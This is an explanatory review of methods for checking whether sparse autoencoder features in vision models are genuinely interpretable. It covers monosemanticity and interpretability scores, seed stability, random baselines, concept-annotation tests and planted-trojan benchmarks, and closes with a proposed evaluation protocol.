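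Good reconstruction evidently doesn't guarantee features that people can describe, but these results are weak evidence that vision SAEs in general have poor features. In the ReLU SAEs, about half of the 12,288 features were active on a typical patch, far more than the 384 or 768 dimensions of the activations being reconstructed. The TopK SAEs used about 2,450 features at a time, while Pach and colleagues allowed about 20. With thousands of active features, an SAE can reconstruct an activation well without separating the concepts in it.

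The very low monosemanticity scores may also come partly from the formula. Chiaburu and colleagues divide the weighted sum by the number of image pairs, whereas the final version of Pach and colleagues' formula divides by the sum of the weights. In the koala example, dividing by the number of pairs would lower the same SAE feature's score from 0.9 to 0.00008. The reduction is larger for sparser features, which could explain why the matching pursuit SAEs scored so low. Chiaburu and colleagues compare their scores with the range of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 in the earlier paper, but the two sets of scores may not be on the same scale.

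The AIS also needs validation. Sixteen people wrote descriptions and predicted activations for two features, which the language model had described as "branches" and "water". Across 14 images, the correlation between people's scores and the language model's was 0.62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The true relationship could be anywhere from almost negligible to very strong. The researchers left out six other images on which the feature was inactive everywhere, because no correlation can be calculated for them.

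Shuffling the captions as a control reduced the AIS from 0.35 to about 0, so the captions do carry useful information. But they also omit details. If a feature tracks the spacing of stripes and the captions mention only stripes, the score will be low even if a person could see the pattern at once. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in captioning and prediction make it unclear how far a low AIS reflects a poor feature. They favour evaluation against known answers, and Klotz and colleagues moved towards this in 2026 by comparing SAE features with annotated concepts.

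### Whether sparsity finds the right directions

The rotation argument does not apply directly to SAEs. An SAE's decoder only adds directions together, so its output is a linear mixture. Locatello and colleagues note that researchers have known since the 1990s that independent sources can be recovered from linear mixtures as long as the sources are not Gaussian. If two features are seldom active together, most activations lie along one of two lines. With an axis along each line, a single number describes most activations, whereas rotated axes need two. Sparsity can therefore distinguish the original axes from rotated ones, which the Gaussians could not do.

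This requires the model's features to be sparse and to combine linearly, and SAE training must find them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the last requirement on artificial data that met the first two. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of SAE on this data, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

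When every direction was equally common, one kind, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations. For one of the three, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned feature. In a more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. All four kinds explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions. The others recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

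Failing on easy artificial data is a bad sign for the three kinds that failed, even if real activations have structure that might help them. TopK's success in the first version shows that the problem can be solved. But with real activations, researchers can't count the features they have missed, and a grid of images for the features they found doesn't show how many are missing.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

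Researchers can test an SAE's features without knowing the correct answer by retraining it with a different random seed and checking which features reappear. In 2025 Thomas Fel, who had also led the work on MACO, and colleagues reported that vision SAEs trained on similar data could learn sharply different dictionaries. They proposed the Archetypal SAE, which makes dictionaries more stable by building each direction as a weighted average of real activations. Li (2026) reports in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* that later work traced this stability to how training starts and how stability is measured. Features can thus reappear because of a shared starting point, so their reappearance alone does not show that they belong to the model.

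Earlier comparisons mostly asked whether two SAEs contain similar directions. Li also asked whether matching features do the same thing. For each setting, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds and matched their features one to one by direction. Li then removed a feature from an encoder's activations and recorded the change in the encoder's output, δ. Removing the matching feature of another SAE gave a second change, δ′. The error is

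Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

and a pair passes if this is at most 0.25. A change in the same direction but half as strong just passes. An equally strong change at an angle of 30° has an error of 0.27 and just fails.

| Encoder and layer | Features in the SAE | Active on a typical patch | Matched pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
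| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

The test is strict enough to be informative, because when Li matched features with those of SAEs whose decoder directions were random, none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. Only slightly more features passed when Li allowed a weighted combination of all the features in the second SAE instead of a single match, so the missing features had not simply been split into several parts.

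So a feature in a published grid might appear in almost any training run, or only with that seed. The percentages probably depend a lot on the training. Li used only 4,000 images for each SAE, and a larger set might have made the dictionaries more alike. The setting with the most passes also had the fewest features and the fewest active at once. It also used a different layer from the worst setting, so we can't tell from the results which of these differences mattered.

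### How well partly random features do

Another way to check a score is to compute it for features that should score badly. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three partly random versions on two language models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3. In the first version, the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and in the second, the encoder keeps its random starting values. In the third, the decoder directions can change during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

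The partly random versions did about as well as a fully trained SAE on every measure. Their automated interpretability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, and they explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when researchers used single features to detect known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers edited facts in the model. The interpretability scores come from a single training run, so a difference of 0.03 is weak evidence that either version is more interpretable.

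The directions are only partly constrained, because a cosine of 0.8 allows each one to turn by up to 37° from its random start. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any chosen target, but turning 37° towards the target can raise this to about 0.6. These features can therefore learn a great deal. Even when the decoder stays random, the encoder can learn which texts should activate each feature, and automated interpretability scores are based on those texts. The experiment is strong evidence that high scores do not validate the learned directions, but much weaker evidence that SAEs learn nothing.

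All of these results concern language models, and the closest comparisons for vision measure different things. Li used random-decoder SAEs to test whether removing a feature has the same effect in another SAE, not whether people or programs can interpret the feature. Olson and colleagues compared SAE features with random directions, using a measure they call ontological coverage. They find the smallest category in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, that contains every ImageNet class on which a feature is active. Coverage is the share of the classes in that category on which the feature is active.

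For example, if a woodwind category contained six classes and a feature was active on exactly those six, the feature's coverage would be 1. If the feature was also active on pianos, the smallest category containing all seven classes might be musical instruments. If that category had 28 classes, coverage would fall to 7/28, or 0.25. A feature active on only one class automatically gets a coverage of 1, so Olson and colleagues also measure how broad the category is.

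Across the 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 SAE features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the model's own units. In layer 36 alone, 90 features each covered several classes perfectly, including features for whales, warships, and sharks and rays. This is evidence that the SAE found meaningful groups far more often than would be expected by chance.

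However, the 479 are only about one SAE feature in a thousand. The measure is strict and doesn't count features for things like striped fur or the colour blue, so most of the others may still be meaningful. The comparison also depends on how sparse the random directions were. A random direction with no threshold would be positive for about half of all images, so it would be very unlikely to select exactly one category. Random features with learned thresholds, like those of Korznikov and colleagues, would be a stronger baseline. Until someone compares them with ordinary SAE features on a vision model, we won't know whether viewers would find the random features' grids nearly as convincing.

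### Overclaiming and weak evidence

A claim can lack good support without being exaggerated. Most claims based on the grids in papers on vision SAEs are like this. The features may well be what their labels suggest, but the researchers did not test whether the features respond to anything else or would reappear with another seed. It is fair to call a claim exaggerated only when a known result contradicts it or when it plainly goes beyond the measurement behind it.

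Locatello and colleagues later tested the common assumption that disentanglement methods reliably learn disentangled representations without labels, and found no evidence for it in over 12,000 models. The models in the earlier traversals may still have behaved exactly as the pictures showed, but a good row of pictures did not establish that the method was reliable.

Olson and colleagues' paper contains a clearer case of an inflated claim, though about accuracy rather than pictures. They write in the abstract that SAE features "improve out-of-distribution generalization", meaning accuracy on images unlike those used for training. Across three encoders and four sets of such images, the SAE version was more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons and less accurate in seven. DINOv2 gained 3.6 percentage points on a set of deliberately difficult photographs but lost 8.8 on paintings, cartoons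 and other artistic images. ResNet became less accurate on all four sets. Elsewhere the researchers more cautiously describe the performance as competitive.

Pach and colleagues write that training for sparsity "inherently induces a better separation of concepts between neurons". They base this on the comparison with ordinary units, but the rescaling may account for much of the difference, so the comparison does not prove the claim. The claim could still be true, and their human study supports the score as a measure of similarity.

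Critics have also drawn conclusions that are too strong. Chiaburu and colleagues claim in a heading that language models' explanations align with human judgement, but the study behind the claim covered only two features, and they call the estimate imprecise in the text below. Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, but the baselines scored 0.79 on reconstruction, compared with 0.85 for the SAEs, and were free to learn much of what they scored well on.

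## Tests in which the right answer is known beforehand

Disputes over exaggerated claims are hard to settle because nobody knows what the features of a trained model stand for. A known-answer test avoids this problem by establishing the correct interpretation before anyone applies the method. Images suit such tests well because people can outline the striped fur in a photograph, paste an object into it, or change a bird's breast from plain to spotted without changing the rest. Researchers can then compare an interpretation with a known answer instead of relying on their own impression of a picture.

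### Counting every firing

Suppose people have labelled 1,000 images, and 100 of them show striped fur. A feature fires on 80 images, of which 60 show it. Three measures describe the match:

- Precision is the share of the feature's firings that show striped fur, 60/80 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the striped images on which the feature fires, 60/100 = 0.60.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images in both groups divided by the number in either, 60/(80 + 100 − 60) = 0.50.

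If a test set has 100 striped images and a feature fires on 60 of them and on 20 other images, its nine strongest activations could still all come from striped images. A viewer shown a grid of those nine would see only stripes, although the feature misses 40 striped images and a quarter of the images it fires on show something else.

IoU combines the two kinds of error, so it penalizes wrong labels that a measure of only one kind could miss. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a unit that fires on all pets and nothing else. Every image it fires on shows an animal, so counting only how many firings fit the label cannot rule out "animal". It also fires on every dog, so counting only how many of the labelled images it fires on cannot rule out "dog". Of the three labels, only "pet" gets an IoU of 1.

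In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used IoU to label the units of image classifiers automatically. They combined several datasets into one called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. Most of these labels mark individual pixels. For each unit, they found the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions in the whole dataset. They enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image, marked the area above this level, and computed the IoU between the marked area and the area labelled with each concept, taking all the images together. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04.

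An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. If the marked area and the concept are equally large, an IoU of 0.04 means that only about 8 per cent of the marked area shows the concept. For a concept that covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels, this is about 15 times what chance would give. The score can therefore support claim 1, that the unit responds to X, without establishing claim 2, that it responds only to X. The units that Bau and colleagues display on their project page, for concepts such as dogs and trains, score between about 0.09 and 0.29. Even at 0.29, under the same assumption, less than half of the marked area would show the concept.

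The fixed activation level also lowers the scores of units that detect common concepts. If a colour covered 20 per cent of all pixels, a unit that marked only that colour could score at most 0.005/0.20 = 0.025, and would fail.

To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 image patches for each unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They included only units for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early classifier, people accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent, because Broden, the dataset that supplied the automatic labels, had too few terms for the simple colours and textures found there.

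Their most important experiment tested whether single units are special. In a version of AlexNet that classifies scenes, they randomly rotated the axes of the activation space formed by the 256 units of that last layer, so that each new axis mixed all the old ones. A later layer could undo the rotation exactly, so the network could classify just as well from the rotated activations. But the number of different concepts that matched an axis fell by 80 per cent.

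With the rectangles in the previous section, we could not tell from the images alone which axes were right. Here the labels provide an outside standard, and the network's own axes match them much better than random axes do. This supports part of claim 4, that X is one of the model's own components, but other directions could match the labels even better. About a fifth as many concepts still had matches after the rotation, so a passing score does not prove that a direction is special.

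### SAE features on birds and street scenes

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared SAE features with human labels in a similar way. They used CUB, a set of bird photographs with labels for 312 attributes such as leg colour, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They trained four kinds of SAE on whole-image representations from CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features. For each label, they looked for the feature whose firings matched it best according to

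F₁ = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

which is 0.67 for the striped-fur feature.

An SAE may split one concept among several features, so the researchers also matched each label with a group of up to three. Their program picks the best feature, sets aside the labelled images it accounts for, and looks for another that fits the rest. The group counts as active if any member is active. Groups matched the labels better than single features for every kind of SAE.

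This rule works when the SAE has split a concept into cases, such as striped bellies on small birds and striped bellies on large ones. It does not work for the example from Klotz and colleagues, in which one feature responds to stripes and another to the belly region. A group made of those two features would also fire on striped wings and plain bellies, because detecting a striped belly requires both features to be active at once.

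A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a match by chance, so the researchers subtracted the score of a same-sized SAE with random weights.

A good match can still be misleading. If most birds with spotted breasts also have streaked wings, a feature for streaked wings will match the label "spotted breast" quite well. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of images that differ in only one respect. They used FLUX.2, an image generator that can edit photographs, to change one attribute of a bird or remove one kind of object from a scene.

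The score for each bird was the change in the features matched to the added attribute, minus the change in the features matched to the removed attribute. For example, an edit might turn a solid breast into a spotted one. If the "spotted" features switch on (a change of +1) and the "solid" features switch off (−1), the score is 1 − (−1) = 2. If neither group changes, the score is 0. The edits to scenes only removed objects, so the highest possible score there was 1. The final score is the average over all pairs. It counts only whether features are on or off, so it misses a feature that becomes much weaker without switching off.

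The researchers still had to inspect the edits by eye. A classifier passed 2,504 of the edited scenes, but people rejected 36 per cent of these, mostly because part of the object was still there. Judging by eye is much safer here than when interpreting a grid, because checking whether an umbrella is still in a picture requires judging only the picture, not the inside of a network. The finished sets contain 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. People checked every pair of scenes but only the suspicious pairs of birds, and Klotz and colleagues estimate the remaining error rate among the birds at roughly 10 per cent.

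The match with the labels and the response to edits both clearly distinguished trained SAEs from an untrained SAE and from random activations. In these two controls, the response to edits was almost zero. Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score, averaged over all features, barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Klotz and colleagues note that the score was not designed to rate a whole SAE, but their result is another reason not to treat visual similarity as proof that a feature has a meaning.

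The two new measures sometimes disagreed. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of birds, the match with the labels improved until the dictionary had 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. In the scenes, the two measures were almost uncorrelated across SAEs when the researchers used groups of features. So a feature can match a label well but not respond when someone changes the thing the label names.

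Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. This advice may not carry over to SAEs trained on far more data, because CUB has only about 6,000 training images and their largest dictionary had only a sixth as many features as the one Stevens and colleagues used. Every SAE matched the labels much less well than simple classifiers trained on those labels. The representations therefore contain information about the attributes that no small group of SAE features isolates.

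### Faults planted on purpose

Researchers use labelled and edited images to test what individual features respond to. They can also plant a fault in a network and see whether pictures help people find it. The correct answer is then a fact about the network's behaviour, which the researchers know because they planted the fault.

For *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50 classifier. A trojan is a fault that makes the network give a particular wrong label when the image contains a trigger. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label any image "bullfrog". Four were styles, so that the network labelled an image "ice cream" if it was redrawn with the texture of elephant skin. The other four were ordinary objects, so that the network might label a photograph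 containing a fork "cicada". To plant a patch or a style, the researchers altered and relabelled one in every 3,000 training images and trained the network a little longer. For the objects, they only relabelled some photographs that already contained them. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

They first tried 16 methods for making saliency maps, and gave them the advantage of images that contained the trigger. Most still struggled to do better than an edge detector at locating a patch.

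They then tested nine methods of feature synthesis, which create images or patches that push the network towards the wrong label. These methods do not need examples of the fault. For each method, 100 people saw ten pictures per fault and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for some of the methods, by type of trigger.

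| Pictures shown | Patches | Styles | Objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualization, drawn by a small network | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Patches from an altered image generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Natural patches | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine methods together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The first two rows show the same unit, the one for the wrong label. In the first, the program adjusts waves, as in the standard recipe, and people did no better than chance. In the second, it adjusts a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours smooth shapes. Changing only how the program represents the image raised the average from 12 to 37 per cent. A picture may therefore not show a fault because of the prior, even though the network has learned the fault thoroughly.

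The best single method uses an image generator to search for patches that cause the wrong label when pasted into many photographs. The "natural patches" are pieces of real images that the network represents much as it does these synthetic ones. Pictures of units inside the network were less useful than pictures of the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually affects many inner units, and that most of what appears in pictures of those units is unrelated to the fault.

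Results for individual faults varied widely around these averages. When the trigger was a fork, 98 per cent of people found it with the best method, but only 1 per cent with a close variant. With the pictures drawn by a small network, none of 100 people identified elephant skin. Random guessing would produce this result less than twice in a million surveys, so the pictures probably led people towards a wrong option. With only twelve faults, a few such cases can change a method's rank. The lead of all nine methods together over the best single one was not statistically significant.

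No method was generally successful with the styles. The results for the objects are more encouraging and show that pictures can help people discover something true about a network. But the task was easier than real debugging, because people chose from a list that contained the answer and the methods were given the faulty label instead of having to find it among the 1,000.

In a later competition, entrants had to identify four secret faults without a list of options. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that two of the five entries found all four triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One produced pictures, and the other, TextCAVs, produced only words. Both compared the faulty network with a clean one. Someone examining an ordinary network for unknown faults usually has no clean copy, so the success of these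 two entries is weaker evidence of how well they would work in that situation than it first seems.

An entry that used feature visualization with a weak prior found three of the four planted features. Its creators first maximised the class score directly, but noticed that the class's stronger features tended to hide the planted one. They reduced this problem by changing the objective.

### Predicting the effect before making the change

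Planted faults show whether a method can find something that affects a model's output, but not what a particular SAE feature does. Stevens and colleagues compare their interventions on features to how biologists test a gene, which is to form a hypothesis, make a change and observe the result.

Their blue-jay and sand examples follow this pattern, but neither is as strict as it could be. The researchers judged "earth, ground" and "water" to be good second choices for the sandy patches, but only after seeing the result. A viewer could probably have found a reason to accept "rock" or "path" as well. The system that assigned these labels was also fairly inaccurate, with an average IoU of 0.35 against human labels, so some patches' labels might have changed because of its errors.

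In a stricter version, the researchers would record their prediction first. For the sand feature, they could write down that most sandy patches will lose the label "sand" and that fewer than 5 per cent of other patches will change label, and name the label that will replace "sand". They would then suppress the feature in photographs they had not used to form the hypothesis, and suppress another equally active feature for comparison. If sandy patches lost their label just as often in the comparison, the result would be weak evidence that the feature represents sand.

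Researchers can also test an interpretation without changing the model, by predicting which images will activate a feature. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that fires on car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes, and they interpret it as an abstract concept of an accident. But it also fires on damaged metal in general, so it may represent that instead. The two interpretations imply different responses to a scrapyard, where there is damaged metal but no accident, and to a cyclist who has fallen off an undamaged bicycle. A few dozen such images would distinguish the interpretations better than more images of crashes.

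### A protocol for the four claims

These experiments suggest a protocol for checking a single feature or a whole SAE. The table shows which claims each step tests, using a supposed striped-fur feature as an example.

| Step | Claim | With the striped-fur feature |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim and what would refute it | All four | "At least 90 per cent of firings show striped fur" |
| Sample features at random | All four, when made about a method | Report how many of 50 random features pass, including the failures |
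| Hide the labels and activations from raters | 1 and 2 | Raters mark striped fur without knowing which images activate the feature |
| Edit the image | 1 | Remove the stripes and nothing else, and check that the activation falls |
| Include weak activations | 2 | Draw images from the whole range in which the feature fires |
| Predict an intervention, then make it | 3 | Name the output that will change when the feature is suppressed |
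| Add random directions and untrained models | 4 | Check that the controls fail the tests that the feature passes |
| Repeat across training runs | 4 | Look for a feature with the same direction and the same effect |

The first step prevents researchers from weakening a claim to fit the evidence. The feature with a precision of 0.75 would fail the 90 per cent test, but a researcher who had written nothing down might say that it responds "mainly" to striped fur. That weaker claim could be true, in which case the researcher should report it instead of the original one.

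Random sampling matters most when someone draws conclusions about a method from individual features. If 40 of 50 randomly chosen features pass, about 80 per cent of the features in that SAE probably would, give or take 11 percentage points. Three examples picked from thousands for their beauty don't support such an estimate. Someone who cares about one particular feature, perhaps because it affects a medical diagnosis, can skip random sampling but should not then generalise from that feature.

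For claim 2, the sample size limits what a clean result can show. If a researcher draws 100 of the feature's firings at random and all of them show striped fur, up to about 3 per cent of all firings could still show something else. Random sampling can easily miss rare exceptions, so it helps to add near misses such as striped fabric and spotted fur. Estimating recall also requires showing raters some images on which the feature does not fire.

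Hiding the labels helps in the other steps too. In the forced-choice experiments, people often did well without understanding the unit. A rater who expects to see stripes will also readily accept a faint stripe. If the grids for real features and random directions appear unlabeled and in mixed order, this leniency affects both equally.

The controls in the seventh row test different things. Random directions in a trained model show whether the method chose better directions than chance, as Bau and colleagues' rotation did for units. An untrained SAE on a trained model shows whether training the SAE added anything. A trained SAE on an untrained model would show how much structure comes from the images themselves, since photographs of tigers already resemble one another. Partly random SAEs are harder to beat than fully random ones, because they did nearly as well as trained SAEs on several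 scores for language models.

Repeated training is the step that takes the most compute, and the comparison should cover what a feature does as well as its direction. Even passing every test in the table does not fully establish claim 4. Every new SAE is built on the assumption that the model adds up a small number of directions, so if the model represents stripes differently, all the runs could produce the same error.

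### Concepts without a label and faults without a planter

A test that uses an annotated dataset can identify only the concepts that someone chose to label. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit will score badly if it matches an understandable concept that Broden lacks. The test may also give such a unit the closest label available. Their program labelled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk", where a person had written "horizontal lines". Both labels fit photographs of streets, but only the second implies that the unit would also respond to a striped shirt.

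A low score may therefore mean that the feature mixes unrelated things, that it tracks something nobody labelled, or that the labels are wrong. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of their unmatched features capture backgrounds or simple visual properties that the model relies on. The best response to a low score is often to write a new description, label fresh images for it, and test the description on those images. Researchers tested the curve detectors this way, using drawings made for the purpose. This method is slow, and it still works only for concepts that a person can describe well enough to label.

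A high score can also mislead, because labels are coarse. If a feature responds to how closely stripes are spaced, it may match the label "striped" well, and an edit that removes the stripes will switch it off. Both tests would support the description "striped", which leaves out the spacing that the feature mainly measures. An edit that changed only the spacing would expose the error, but researchers would have to think of trying it.

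The main worry about planted faults is that they are too easy to find. Casper and colleagues note that planting tends to create a strong association between trigger and label, whereas a natural fault may be weaker. A natural fault may also depend on a combination of ordinary things, such as a certain background together with poor lighting. They do not consider their benchmark sufficient to prove that a tool is useful, and because it has only twelve faults and one kind of question, they are unsure how much a failure counts against a tool. It seems reasonable to try a method on real models if it can find a strong fault of the kind someone is looking for, and to be wary of it if it cannot.

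How easily people find a planted fault depends on more than its strength. The patches caused the wrong label at least 92 per cent of the time and the objects only 31 to 43 per cent of the time, yet people who saw all nine methods' pictures identified the objects more often. This may be partly because the answer options were words for the objects and images for the patches. A fairer test of difficulty would plant the same trigger at several strengths, by relabelling fewer and fewer training images, and record the point at which people stop finding it. That would show roughly how weak a natural fault of the same kind could be before people could no longer find it from the pictures.
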